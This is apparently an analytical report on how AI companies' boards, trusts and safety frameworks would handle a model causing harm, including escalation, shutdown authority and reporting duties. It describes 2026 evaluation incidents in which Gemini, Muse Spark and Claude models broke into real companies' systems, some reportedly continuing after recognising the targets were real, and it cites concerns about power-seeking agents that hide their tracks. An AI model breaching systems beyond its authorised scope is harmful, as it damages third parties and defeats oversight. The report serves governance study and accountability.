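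If the engineer does reach the SAG chair, the chair "should" contact management. The published rules set no deadline for telling the SSC. If somebody telephoned Kolter anyway, he would have to find enough colleagues to make a decision, because the agreements give the power to require mitigation measures to the committee, not to him as its chair. The committee might then have to consider whether its power covers a model that nobody was about to release.

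OpenAI's published incident procedure commits it to report to authorities "within the required deadlines" where a law requires a report. The report is to draw on information from "the investigation and remediation phase", but little investigation will have been done by 02:00. OpenAI also considers whether any other outreach is "advisable". Unless a law required OpenAI to tell the hospital, the procedure would leave that decision to its judgement, even though no other call that night would help the doctors more.

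### Who informs the committee

Critics think the SSC depends on management for information, much as the old board depended on Altman. The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its charitable work. The group also found no public record of whether the SSC knew about earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face breach.

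Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a grantmaking organisation. He had been asked about research staff, so he may have meant only that the Foundation doesn't run experiments. The description is still strange, because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" and arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays has since weakened that claim. The criticism about information is harder to dismiss, because the SSC can only delay a model it knows is a problem.

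OpenAI does not appear to have answered that criticism directly, but its agreements contain part of an answer. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. This prevents managers from telling the company's board about a danger while leaving him out, but they could still withhold the information from both. For example, these rights would not have helped Kolter learn of Microsoft's alleged test of GPT-4 in India without the board's knowledge.

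The Foundation has a stronger power that it may not be using. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and model access that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The SSC could use this power to get its own analysts, who would have access to the company's monitoring systems and instructions to call a committee member when something looks wrong.

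The SSC depends on safety staff who were reorganised in mid-2026. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety executive, left in July. Saachi Jain temporarily took over, reporting to Glaese, and OpenAI kept the post of Head of Preparedness, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and a day later added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". A spokesperson said that the research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

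The two sides disagree about whether a separate team still exists, which is a narrower dispute than the headlines implied. Neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. For the SSC, it matters more whether one person sees all the evidence and can bring it to the directors. According to OpenAI, that person is Jain, who works for the management that the committee is supposed to oversee.

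Christiano's appointment gives the SSC a member who can question technical staff in detail. He once worked at OpenAI and has spent much of his career on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called these figures subjective beliefs.

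Christiano argues that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research themselves, and that the resulting feedback could produce superintelligent systems within months. He also argues that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can, as developers do now, could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He thinks recent incidents suggest this danger is more than theoretical. He does not believe the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

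He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He wrote that by joining he neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He was encouraged that the other members of the SSC, the board and management were taking the risks seriously.

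Even expert directors depend on the information they receive. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. If they can report directly to the SSC, the committee will no longer have to rely only on managers to learn when those safeguards are failing.

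## Anthropic's board, trust and Responsible Scaling Officer

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the company's directors. Anthropic created the Trust to keep its board attentive to the public interest. A Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The policy sets out what the officer, the board and the Trust do when Anthropic assesses a model's risks, but gives none of them a specific role in a sudden emergency.

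### How the Trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust into its investment documents in 2021, though the Trust was not due to elect a director until 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

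Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, still chairs the Trust, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Other members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Anthropic announced on 21 October 2026 that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined the Trust (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*).

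The Trust elects and removes directors through Class T, a special class of stock that only it holds. The number of seats it controls grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

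According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the directors refused to act against him, the trustees would first have to find and appoint new ones, which would be slow. Anthropic wants the trustees to focus on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing them to market. It does not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions.

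The trustees' Class T stock entitles them to notice of "certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business". This notice seems to cover mergers and similar transactions, much like the notices that OpenAI's Foundation must give California. It probably wouldn't cover a model attacking a hospital. Neither Anthropic's description of the Trust nor the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees a right to be told about an emergency.

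### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the American public, on 26 October and became a listed company on 19 November. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at Anthropic can actually say no when safety conflicts with commercial pressure.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that public investors cannot outvote them even if they buy every share on offer. The Trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei,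 its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic wrote. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power over the board. Anthropic expected most amendments, though, to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders.

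In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on certain special matters. If thezvi is right, the Trust is well protected from outside investors but poorly protected from the founders and employees, the people it is most likely to confront. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023, but Anthropic's staff might be able to vote with the founders instead.

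Anthropic defends the failsafe by saying that the Trust is an experiment and that people rarely get such things right on the first try. It also said it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to other companies. The Trust's experimental status is a fair reason to allow amendments, and the supermajority requirement makes them hard to pass. But the failsafe also limits the trustees' independence, as the founders know, and trustees who expect to lose a vote may avoid provoking one.

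A second doubt is whether the trustees have the right expertise. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of Shah, Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs partly support this, although a former central banker probably knows more than most people about making decisions in a crisis. The trustees also don't have to judge the models alone, because in April 2026 Anthropic gave them the right to call in outside reviewers.

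### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer is a designated staff member who approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of rule-breaking and interprets the policy when its wording is unclear. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The latest appears to be version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

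Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and explains why the company believes the benefits justify those dangers. The officer's most important power, shared with the chief executive, is to make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree. The policy seems to require both to approve, which would give the officer a veto. But the officer is an employee, and the policy does not prevent the chief executive from replacing them.

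The board and the Trust receive information at different points:

| Event | Board | LTBT | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive and officer approve a Risk Report | Receives the report, the decision and staff feedback | Receives the same | "Promptly" after approval |
| Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky | Must approve the report | Must approve the report | No deadline, but Anthropic needs the approval |
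| Plans and developments related to Risk Reports | No separate briefing required | Receives briefings | "Regularly" |
| Staff report possible rule-breaking | Receives an update | Not mentioned | Quarterly |
| Anthropic confirms rule-breaking that involves a material safety risk | Receives notice | Not mentioned | "Promptly" |
| Anthropic changes the policy | Must approve | Must be consulted | Before the change |
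| A model begins causing harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Trust's strongest direct power is over what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might argue, for example, that releasing a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors already offer similar ones. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the officer cannot approve the Risk Report alone, and the trustees can withhold their approval without replacing any directors. But management writes the report, so it has considerable influence over whether the argument appears to play a major role.

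Version 3.2, of April 2026, also lets the trustees ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. They must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. This gives the trustees a source of information other than management, which critics say OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has lacked. Anthropic has also agreed to embed outside evaluators in the company, as thezvi notes. But Anthropic asks Risk Report reviewers to comment within 30 days, so a review could help the trustees learn why an emergency happened but would come too late to help them stop it.

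The directors may also hear about decisions later than they once did. For models that needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the chief executive and the officer to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to proceed "before moving forward". The 2026 policy has them do so after they approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic does not produce for every new model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not require anyone to show the analysis to the directors first.

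### The promises that Anthropic dropped

The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The October 2024 version kept that commitment and expanded the officer's duties. It also dropped the plan for the board to approve safety tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often.

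Two minor revisions followed, so the 2025 text is a good guide to how the promise was supposed to work. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of protection. If those were impossible too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights (the files that contain the trained model) if it could not keep them secure. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

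Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, made the promise to pause depend on competitors. Anthropic now commits to delaying development if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also commits to delaying if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Both commitments apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

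Anthropic argues that a company which pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. This argument is serious but not entirely new. A footnote in the 2025 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but that gives people outside the company much less to rely on than a promise to pause would.

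The argument about competitors applies to pauses that last for months, but it has little force in the test case, because halting one unreleased model for a weekend would hardly help a rival. Anthropic dropped two promises that were more useful for that kind of emergency, and their removal attracted less attention. The 2025 policy promised that the company would develop procedures for incidents such as stolen model weights or severe weaknesses in a released model, including ways to restrict access in a safety emergency, and that it would "run exercises to ensure our readiness". Version 3.4 contains neither promise. Anthropic may well still have the procedures and hold the drills, but its main safety policy no longer requires them.

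The policy also no longer contains a promise to contact the government. In 2025 Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the basic level of protection. The notice concerned a model's capabilities, had no deadline, and would not have covered an attack in progress. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to sharing policy recommendations about biological and chemical threats with policymakers, and leaves legal duties to separate documents.

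### Reporting a breach of the policy

An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously or under their own name. They can choose from recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed Anthropic's separate noncompliance policy and found that anonymous reports go through a tool called NAVEX. Research partners and organisations that evaluate the models can apparently use the process too. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

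Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and keep a record. The policy does not specify who investigates, although "receiving and addressing" reports is one of the officer's duties. Anthropic updates the board quarterly on all reports, including those it could not confirm. It tells the board sooner only if it has confirmed a report and decided that the report involves a material safety risk. In that case, Anthropic "may" also tell the public.

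The 2025 policy made the Responsible Scaling Officer personally responsible for promptly notifying the board of any noncompliance that posed a material risk. The newer wording assigns this duty to the company and also requires it to confirm a report of noncompliance first. If the investigation is slow, the board could hear weeks after the original warning, even if the company notifies it promptly after confirmation. Directors get fewer false alarms this way, but they may learn of a problem too late to prevent harm.

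If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a director. This rule is valuable because it gives an Anthropic employee with evidence against the officer an official way to report it, without having to send disappearing messages as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. Those could go to the officer, who makes the main decisions jointly with him, or to another executive, who may well work for him.

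The process is also limited to reports of noncompliance. AIWI stresses that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under policies that it had not published. More importantly for an emergency, a model can escape from a test in which everyone followed the rules, and an employee who reported this would not strictly be reporting noncompliance.

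The lapses that Anthropic disclosed from the policy's first year were small. For example, one set of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But a process that works for lapses like these may still be too slow when a model is attacking someone.

### The breaches of 2026

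Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests in 2026, the earliest in April. Anthropic halted evaluations on 23 July, disclosed the breaches on 30 July and disclosed a fourth case in September.

These dates show when Anthropic acted and when it told the public, but not when the Responsible Scaling Officer, the directors, the trustees or the three organisations found out. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish that information.

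More than three months may have passed between the first breach and the halt. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed, the company had a problem with detection, and a rule about telling the board within an hour would have made no difference. If somebody had noticed and the tests continued, the problem was with escalation or the authority to stop the tests. The dates fit either explanation, and the explanation may differ between breaches.

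The policy might not have brought the breaches to the board quickly. A badly set-up test is not obviously a violation of the policy, so the duty to notify directors of confirmed violations might not have applied. The board would more likely have learned of the breaches from the next Risk Report, in which Anthropic must discuss noteworthy cases where its safety measures differed from what it had described earlier. But these reports appear months apart, and each covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. An executive could have called a director in April even if no rule required it.

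The week between the halt and the disclosure is harder to judge. A company needs some time to work out what its models did, and publishing too early could help other attackers. If Anthropic privately told the affected organisations on the first day, waiting a week to tell everyone else was reasonable. If those organisations also had to wait, they lost a week they could have spent checking their systems for damage.

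Version 3.4 took effect 15 days before Anthropic halted the evaluations. Its list of changes includes the definition of automated research and the rules for sharing unredacted reports with staff, but no new procedure for incidents.

### The hospital emergency under Anthropic's rules

Anthropic has ambitious plans for detecting an emergency like the one in the test case. It intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by its models and staff, a state it calls "eyes on everything". If Anthropic achieves this and somebody is on duty to read the results, the engineer should get the alert quickly.

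The Responsible Scaling Policy would then give the engineer little help, and it may not apply. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The failure of one hospital network is far less severe, so the engineer would face the same dispute about scale as at OpenAI.

The policy doesn't forbid the on-call engineer from stopping the model. Anthropic has said that it is free to pause development in any circumstances, but the policy doesn't specify whether an on-call engineer may do so on the company's behalf. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to continue developing or deploying models and is therefore the obvious person to call, but the policy doesn't require the officer or a deputy to be available at night.

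If the officer wanted to involve the board, it would be best to start with its safety and risk committee. According to KSL, the members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A formal decision would normally need both of them, so the committee could be unable to make one if either didn't answer the phone. Narasimhan might be awake, because 02:00 in San Francisco is late morning in Switzerland, where Novartis has its headquarters. Even if both joined the call, the committee would need authority from the board to order the model stopped.

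The trustees could do almost nothing that night, because their power to replace directors would not help the patients. They might still deserve to know, and one of them might have useful contacts in government.

The policy also gives the engineer no instructions about the hospital. Whether its staff learned what was attacking them would depend on the law, Anthropic's other procedures, and whether someone at the company thought to call them.

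## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta develops its Muse models itself. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. A warning that goes past management can therefore only reach the board of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, and founders control most of the votes that elect those boards.

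### What founder control means for directors

Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, hold shares with ten votes each, while the shares most other investors own carry one vote or none. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX.

These votes generally let the founders replace the directors, who keep their legal powers until that happens. In an emergency, Meta's board could order staff to stop a model, but Zuckerberg could then remove the directors and have their successors reverse the order. How long this took would depend partly on whether the company's rules let shareholders act without a meeting. Directors who expect to be overruled this way may never give the order. OpenAI's old board gave in within five days, although nobody could vote its members out.

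Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives, so their boards can't dismiss them for long without their agreement. At Alphabet, Page and Brin handed the job of chief executive to Sundar Pichai in 2019, so the board could dismiss him as long as the two founders didn't object.

Founder control could also help in an emergency. Zuckerberg could withdraw Meta's main model for months without fearing that investors would remove him. But the outcome would depend on one person's judgement, which Helen Toner warned against.

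The duty of oversight may also be harder to enforce at these companies. Food safety was central to Blue Bell's business, whereas Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and SpaceX launches rockets. Their directors could argue that dangerous AI models are one risk among many, though that argument weakens as the companies spend more on AI. SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas, whose courts would not be bound by Delaware's rulings.

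### Google DeepMind

The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, published on 17 April. It relies on "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. When a model reaches that threshold, Google "will assess" how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan.

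Google can release a model that has reached a critical level only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This requirement is firm, but outsiders can't tell who makes the decision, because Google does not identify an officer or council, or mention Alphabet's board. The February 2025 version was more specific and listed the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council among the bodies that would approve response plans.

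Version 3.1 added a governance section, in which Google says it has "clearly defined" responsibilities and "escalation procedures" but does not describe them. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds little external accountability in the framework. Google may well have a fuller internal document, but people outside the company would have no way to check whether anyone followed it.

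Google DeepMind's framework is much stricter about releasing models than about testing them. If a model could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before external deployment, but "not internal deployment or further development". For models that could speed up AI research or evade human oversight, the requirement also covers high-risk uses inside Google, but not further development. The framework requires adequate security for the model's weights throughout, but it would not require anyone to halt a test because the model had become highly capable at hacking.

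Google's promise to inform governments is similarly limited. If a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate authorities. The promise has no deadline and depends on a model's capabilities, so an attack by a model below the critical level would not trigger it. The framework contains no emergency steps. The closest thing is round-the-clock incident response, which it lists as a possible security measure against the theft of model weights.

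### Meta

Meta is the only one of the three to identify its decision-makers. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, 7 April 2026), the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk "will assign" each advanced model a risk level. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) identifies the Chief AI Officer as Alexandr Wang. Either official can apparently approve a release, although another passage of the framework requires Wang's approval. The director works under Wang and so assesses the risk of models that Wang is responsible for.

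At Meta, a team from several disciplines reviews the evidence "as needed", but the company does not describe a standing safety council. Meta's board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". The framework gives the board no other role, and it does not mention a board committee or require anyone to tell the directors about a dangerous model.

The 2026 version also changed Meta's instruction for models at its highest risk level, "critical", from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new framework as more rigorous, and in some ways it is. A model now counts as critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the old standard was mainly whether it would "uniquely enable" one. Meta also still promises not to continue developing a critical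 model until it has validated safeguards. But the new instruction requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, while an engineer on duty at night could carry out an instruction to stop without making that judgement.

Meta is developing a process that will let employees report breaches of the framework and any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. This is broader than Anthropic's process, which covers only noncompliance. The weakness of Meta's process is that even a complaint about Wang would go to him, because every report ultimately goes to Wang and the director as well as to an internal governance team.

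Meta's incident response programme includes "reporting critical incidents as appropriate", without specifying to whom. Meta will also give authorities a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, again "as appropriate", so officials cannot tell from these commitments whether Meta would contact them.

### xAI

xAI (2026) has the clearest emergency steps of the three, in the framework that took effect on 30 June. Its staff monitor for "critical incidents or imminent threats" through internal alerts, warnings from employees and even public comments on X. If users' accounts are involved, xAI "may take steps" to cut them off. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response.

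These steps are options, and the framework does not specify who may choose them. It assigns risks to unnamed "risk owners" without identifying an officer, a safety council or a board. A risk owner may have the authority to shut a system down, or may only be responsible for recognizing when a shutdown is needed.

xAI uses the firmest wording of the three about informing governments. It "will provide" the authorities with a copy of its incident report by the legal deadline where the law requires a report. This commits xAI to little more than obeying the law, and waiting for a finished incident report would delay any warning. The previous version, xAI (2025), stated that it complied with California's AI transparency act, one of the laws that require such reports.

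A well-written paragraph about shutdowns is weak evidence of how a company would behave. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lowered xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index covers far more than emergencies, so the failing grade doesn't establish that xAI would handle an emergency badly.

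### The hospital emergency under the three frameworks

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | "Appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk | Not identified |
| Advisory council | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |
| Parent company's board | Not mentioned | "Provides oversight" of compliance | Not mentioned |
| Stopping a running model | No steps | No steps | "May" shut it down |
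| Telling a government | "Aim to share", if a critical level is reached | "As appropriate" | "Will provide" a report if the law requires one |
| Telling the hospital | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

At xAI, the on-call engineer could point to a sentence that allows the company to shut the model down, but would still need to know whether an engineer may make that decision for xAI. At Meta, the engineer would know whom to call, but the framework does not provide a deputy if neither Wang nor the director can be reached. At Google, what the engineer should do would depend on the company's unpublished escalation procedures.

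The engineer may well be able to stop the model at all three companies. Large technology companies commonly let on-call staff take a failing system offline, and their internal instructions may cover AI models too.

The hospital would probably be worse off. Google "may also consider disclosing information to other external organizations", but for shared learning and coordination, which is very different from telling a doctor why the computers have failed. All three frameworks predate the voluntary White House Accord that the companies signed in September 2026.

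### The breaches in Irregular's tests

Two of these companies faced real incidents in 2026. Both incidents began in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that several AI developers pay to measure how well their models can hack. Irregular asks a model to break into a fictional company on a simulated network. In some tests, the machines had internet access by mistake, and a fictional target's name matched a real web address.

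In May, Google's Gemini model entered the protected systems of three real companies. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that in one run Gemini tried passwords repeatedly until it got in. In two other runs, it found login details in public repositories and used them. Google said Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that it caused no damage.

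Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July, two to three months after they happened, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular told it and about four months after the breaches, and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

It is unclear when the three companies found out. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said in a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, "We ensured the three entities were made aware." The quote does not include a date or make clear whether Google or Irregular told them. If they found out in early August, they had gone at least two months without knowing that outside software had guessed or found their passwords.

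Meta's case became public sooner. On 5 August, The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during one of Irregular's tests, and Meta confirmed the breach later that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta had learned of it from Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, so Meta had probably known for about a week. Neither the date of the breach nor the date the victim was told seems to be public.

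Meta promised to "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), but it does not appear to have published one by mid-November. The retrospective could show whether Muse Spark changed anything in the victim's systems. The Information reported that it did, but Meta had not confirmed this as of August (ComplexDiscovery, *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*).

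Nobody was watching these tests closely enough. Anthropic found its own breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It writes that neither it nor its testing partner had known about the faulty internet connection. If so, the long gap between Anthropic's first breach and its halt was a failure to detect the problem rather than to escalate it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had better monitoring. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during its own tests of OpenAI's models and contained the activity within about an hour.

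There may be more cases. The Record found that Irregular, in an August post about its findings, wrote of "several" and "a handful" of incidents but gave no total. Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

### Is ordinary crisis management enough?

Big companies routinely handle security breaches and product failures. They have security staff on duty at night, lawyers who know the reporting rules, and a chief executive with undisputed authority. Special structures can slow the response, because a committee such as OpenAI's has to gather enough members before it can decide. An engineer at Google at least has a single chain of command, which might save more lives than a well-designed trust.

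This argument is persuasive about stopping a model, but the Gemini case gives it little support on notification. A clear chain of command made no difference for the first two or three months, because Google evidently did not know about the breaches. Google knew about them by the end of July but chose not to announce them. Its reasons were that Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model and that the behaviour was not misalignment, meaning the model had not acted against its developers' intentions.

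Google may have decided quickly and in an orderly way, but it used the wrong test. Whether Gemini behaved well matters to Google and to safety researchers, and the model can fairly be given some credit for stopping. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, carried on after recognising that its targets were real. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered the three companies' systems, and the owners needed to know about the entry whatever the model did next.

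Google's silence probably did little harm to other developers. Anthropic had disclosed the same fault on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta had done so by 5 August, so anyone who hired Irregular could already have known to check. But the public did not learn for another six weeks that a fourth major developer was affected.

OpenAI and Anthropic did better on disclosure than Google and Meta. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI's account was public by 5 August, when the software developer Willison (2026) linked to it. Anthropic published its account a week after it halted its tests. Google and Meta, the two companies without special structures, confirmed their cases only after journalists reported them.

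The available evidence does not justify crediting the Safety and Security Committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust for this. There is no public sign that either pressed for disclosure, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, which made silence riskier. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of governance from that of publicity.

Google's framework gave it no reason to act differently, because the promise to share information covers only models at a critical level and applies only to governments. If a rule had required Google to tell a system's owners within a day of discovering that its models had entered the system, that would have resolved the matter of the three companies without a special board or trust.

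## The legal deadlines for telling a government

Several AI companies promise to notify the authorities when the law requires it. The most important law requiring this so far is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours when someone's life is in immediate danger. But few events count as critical safety incidents, and in most of those that do, someone has already been hurt.

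### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework, run an anonymous reporting channel for staff, and pay the law's fines for violations.

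It is hard for outsiders to know which companies are covered, because companies often don't publish how much computing power a model took. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. xAI probably qualifies as large now too, because SpaceX bought it in February and the law counts affiliates' revenue. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

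### What counts as a critical safety incident

The Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. A theft that hurts nobody doesn't count.
2. **A catastrophe.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
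3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. The Legislature did not define "loss of control".
4. **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded.

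A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

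These conditions exclude some very serious events. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person, however large, falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently too small. Several separate accidents that together kill hundreds might not qualify either, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident.

Deception is the only one of the four that a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. It is also the hardest to establish, because the company has to judge whether its model deceived it and what that implies about the chance of a catastrophe.

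### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

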